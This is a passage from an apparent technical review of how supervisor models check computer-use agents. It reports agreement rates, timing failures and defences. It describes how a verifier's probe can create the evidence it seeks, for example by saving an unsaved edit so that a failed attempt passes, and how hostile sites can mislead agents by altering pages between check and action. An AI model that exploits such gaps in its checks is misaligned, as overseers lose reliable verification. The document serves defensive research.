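On 414 OSWorld attempts, the trained 4-billion-parameter Judge agreed with the scripts 74.09% of the time without probing and 82.00% with up to two rounds of it. The 5.36-point advantage over GPT-5.4 that the paper emphasizes is an average over desktop, phone and web tasks. On desktop tasks the advantage was under one point, as GPT-5.4 in the same role scored 81.40% with examples in its prompt and 81.88% without them. VeriCUA's Probe used 56.9% fewer tokens on these tasks than the GPT-5.4 version with examples. On web tasks, even VeriCUA agreed with the scripts only 62.75% of the time.

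The Probe needs fewer steps when requests are more specific. In one task, the judge had to confirm that a presentation program's Presenter Console was off. VeriCUA's check included the menu path to the setting, and the Probe reached it in two steps. When the check left out the path, the Probe took nine steps and found no answer. The Probe's size did not affect agreement, which was about 82% with both the 4-billion-parameter and 35-billion-parameter versions.

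VAGEN's method seems to need a stronger model than VeriCUA's method does. In the VeriCUA team's test, VAGEN's method agreed with the scripts on only 65.34% of the OSWorld attempts when run on the untrained 4-billion-parameter model.

### Probes that change what they inspect

A probe that alters the machine can create the evidence the supervisor is looking for. If the actor edits a document but does not save it, and the supervisor presses Ctrl+S before opening the file, the supervisor will find the edit on disk and accept the attempt. Similarly, *OpenComputer*'s test software attempts a final save in some applications before the scripts run, so an agent that did not save its work may still get credit.

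Probing can also spoil correct work. A supervisor comparing the two sheets might click the Q2 tab and leave it selected. If the supervisor then tells the actor to redo the export because the file is in the wrong folder, the actor may export the wrong sheet.

Both systems rely largely on instructions to prevent this. VeriCUA's prompt tells the Probe not to save, delete or edit anything. VAGEN has a read-only rule only when it verifies the same attempt several times and takes a majority vote. A second model helps enforce the rule by judging the proposed actions. VAGEN did nearly as well in this mode without the rule, which suggests that it seldom changed anything important. Still, Cui and colleagues recommend running VAGEN in a sandbox with limited permissions, and say that verifiers in real use should be read-only.

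An experiment's design can also hide this kind of damage. The VeriCUA team recorded the true outcome before the Probe touched the machine, and gave each trial its own copy of the finished attempt. Shi and colleagues waited until their judge had finished its inspection, then ran the script that supplied the correct answer. Their label matches the state the judge saw, but if the judge had saved a document that the agent left unsaved, the script would have wrongly confirmed that the attempt succeeded.

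The safest place to run the probe is a snapshot of the user's computer without network access, where it can't send anything. If that isn't possible, reading a file is less risky than clicking through the program.

### What access to the files doesn't solve

*StateAct* checks completion with a separate model that receives only the user's instruction and access to the machine. This model never sees the actor's account of its work, which should reduce agreement bias. It must find the result the user asked for, and may not accept as proof a separate file that the actor created. If it finds a fault, the actor can try again, up to three times.

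In one task, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A file in the Downloads folder contained all 14, but the check detected that the calendar's own storage contained only eight. The check is good at finding results that are missing, unsaved or in the wrong place.

The check is much worse at finding wrong values. It accepted 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. The true rate of missed errors is probably lower, because results that the actor repaired after a rejection would no longer be among the 76. The check has no answer key, so it has to work out the right values itself. If the actor added up the wrong invoices, the check can read the total correctly and still accept it. These are mostly reasoning errors, and better access to the machine doesn't remove them.

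### When the screen changes before the click

A supervisor can also be right about the screen it checked and approve an action that lands on a different one. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, divide a step into four events: the interface changes, an observation of it becomes available, the agent commits to an action, and the application receives the action. Timing can then cause four kinds of failure:

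- **Missed:** the relevant information disappears before the agent observes it.
- **Stale:** newer information is available, but the agent decides on the basis of an older screenshot.
- **Invalidated:** the action is right when the agent commits to it and wrong by the time the application receives it.
- **Late:** the action arrives after the opportunity has passed.

Most benchmarks effectively pause while the agent thinks. To see what this hides, Chen and Wang built five small tasks and ran each in three versions. In the paused version, nothing changes while the agent thinks. In the replay version, the agent sees changes as they happen, but an answer that was right for the first screen still counts as correct. In the live version, the action must be right for the screen at the moment it arrives.

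Qwen3.8-27B clicked a disappearing notification in every paused and replay trial but in none of the live ones, because it took 5.3 seconds and the notification lasted four. In another task, the agent had to click a slowly drifting balloon. It again succeeded in every paused and replay trial and failed every live one. It met the deadline each time, but in the live trials it clicked where the balloon had been.

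They then compared three ways of dealing with a change that occurs while the model is deciding. The agent can keep its action, run the model again on a new screenshot, or update only the outdated detail, such as the coordinates. The table shows successes out of 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B:

| What changes | Keep the action | Run the model again | Update the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
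| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once and then stays put | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code is replaced once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Running the model again added up to 6.1 seconds, enough to turn a hit into a miss at the lowest of these speeds. An update took about a thousandth of a second. However, Chen and Wang wrote the updates specifically for these tasks, and an update can't help when the right action changes, as in a task where a trading signal reversed and the agent needed to make a new decision.

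Targets seldom drift in office software. Changes there are usually more like the jump. A dialog that pops up stays until somebody closes it, so looking at the screen again works. The results still matter for supervisors because a pre-execution check takes time. HiViG, for example, roughly doubled the time per step with one of its actors. Unless the system refreshes the action afterwards, a careful check makes the action more likely to be out of date.

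### Checking again immediately before execution

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It has long been known in operating systems, where a program checks a file and then opens it by name, but the name may refer to a different file by then. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on 14 browser tasks, nine on their own pages and five on real websites, in which something changed between the observation and the action. Ordinary advertisements and price updates can cause such changes. A hostile site can also cause them, and can mislead the agent this way without putting instructions on the screen.

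All ten agents made mistakes. Three of them handled layout changes because they select elements by their identity in the page rather than by coordinates. They can click a button that has moved, and the action fails harmlessly if the button has disappeared. But these three agents still acted on outdated prices and expired codes.

The remedy is a second check that doesn't use a model. While the agent is deciding, code in the browser records changes to the page's elements, its text and the size of visible elements, but ignores cosmetic changes such as a new background color. Immediately before the action, the software checks this record. If it contains any changes, the software cancels the action and alerts the user. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

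Jiang and colleagues added this check to one of the agents and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent acted wrongly at least once in every case without the check, and never with it. Merely warning the model in its prompt that pages can change had no effect. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step, while the model's reasoning took 5 to 15 seconds.

A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the final check and the action. A rough calculation shows how much the check reduces the risk. Suppose that a change which would invalidate the pending action comes along every ten minutes on average, at random. An agent that thinks for ten seconds before each of 50 actions is exposed for 500 seconds in total, so the chance of at least one such change is

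$$1 - e^{-500/600} \approx 57\%$$

With a gap of 0.13 seconds per action, the exposure falls to 6.5 seconds and the chance to about 1%.

The experiment doesn't measure false alarms, though, because every case contained a harmful change. Software that canceled every action would have had the same perfect result. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that rotating advertisements and other harmless updates can cause unnecessary interruptions. An agent that stops for every such update might never finish its task on a busy news site.

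A supervisor could avoid many of these interruptions by rechecking only the details its approval depended on. Before a click on Save, it would recheck the selected sheet, the folder, the file name and the position of the button. If only the button has moved, code can correct the coordinates, as in Chen and Wang's updates, but if the folder has changed, the actor has to decide again. In UFO², a developer could add these details to the test that precedes each action in a batch.

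The check and the action would have to be a single operation to close the remaining gap. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers accept an action with a condition and carry it out only if the condition still holds at that moment. Browsers have no such command yet. It could prevent a click on the wrong element, but it could not detect a price change on the seller's server that the page does not show yet. To prevent a purchase at the wrong price, the seller would have to accept an order that is valid only up to a stated price.
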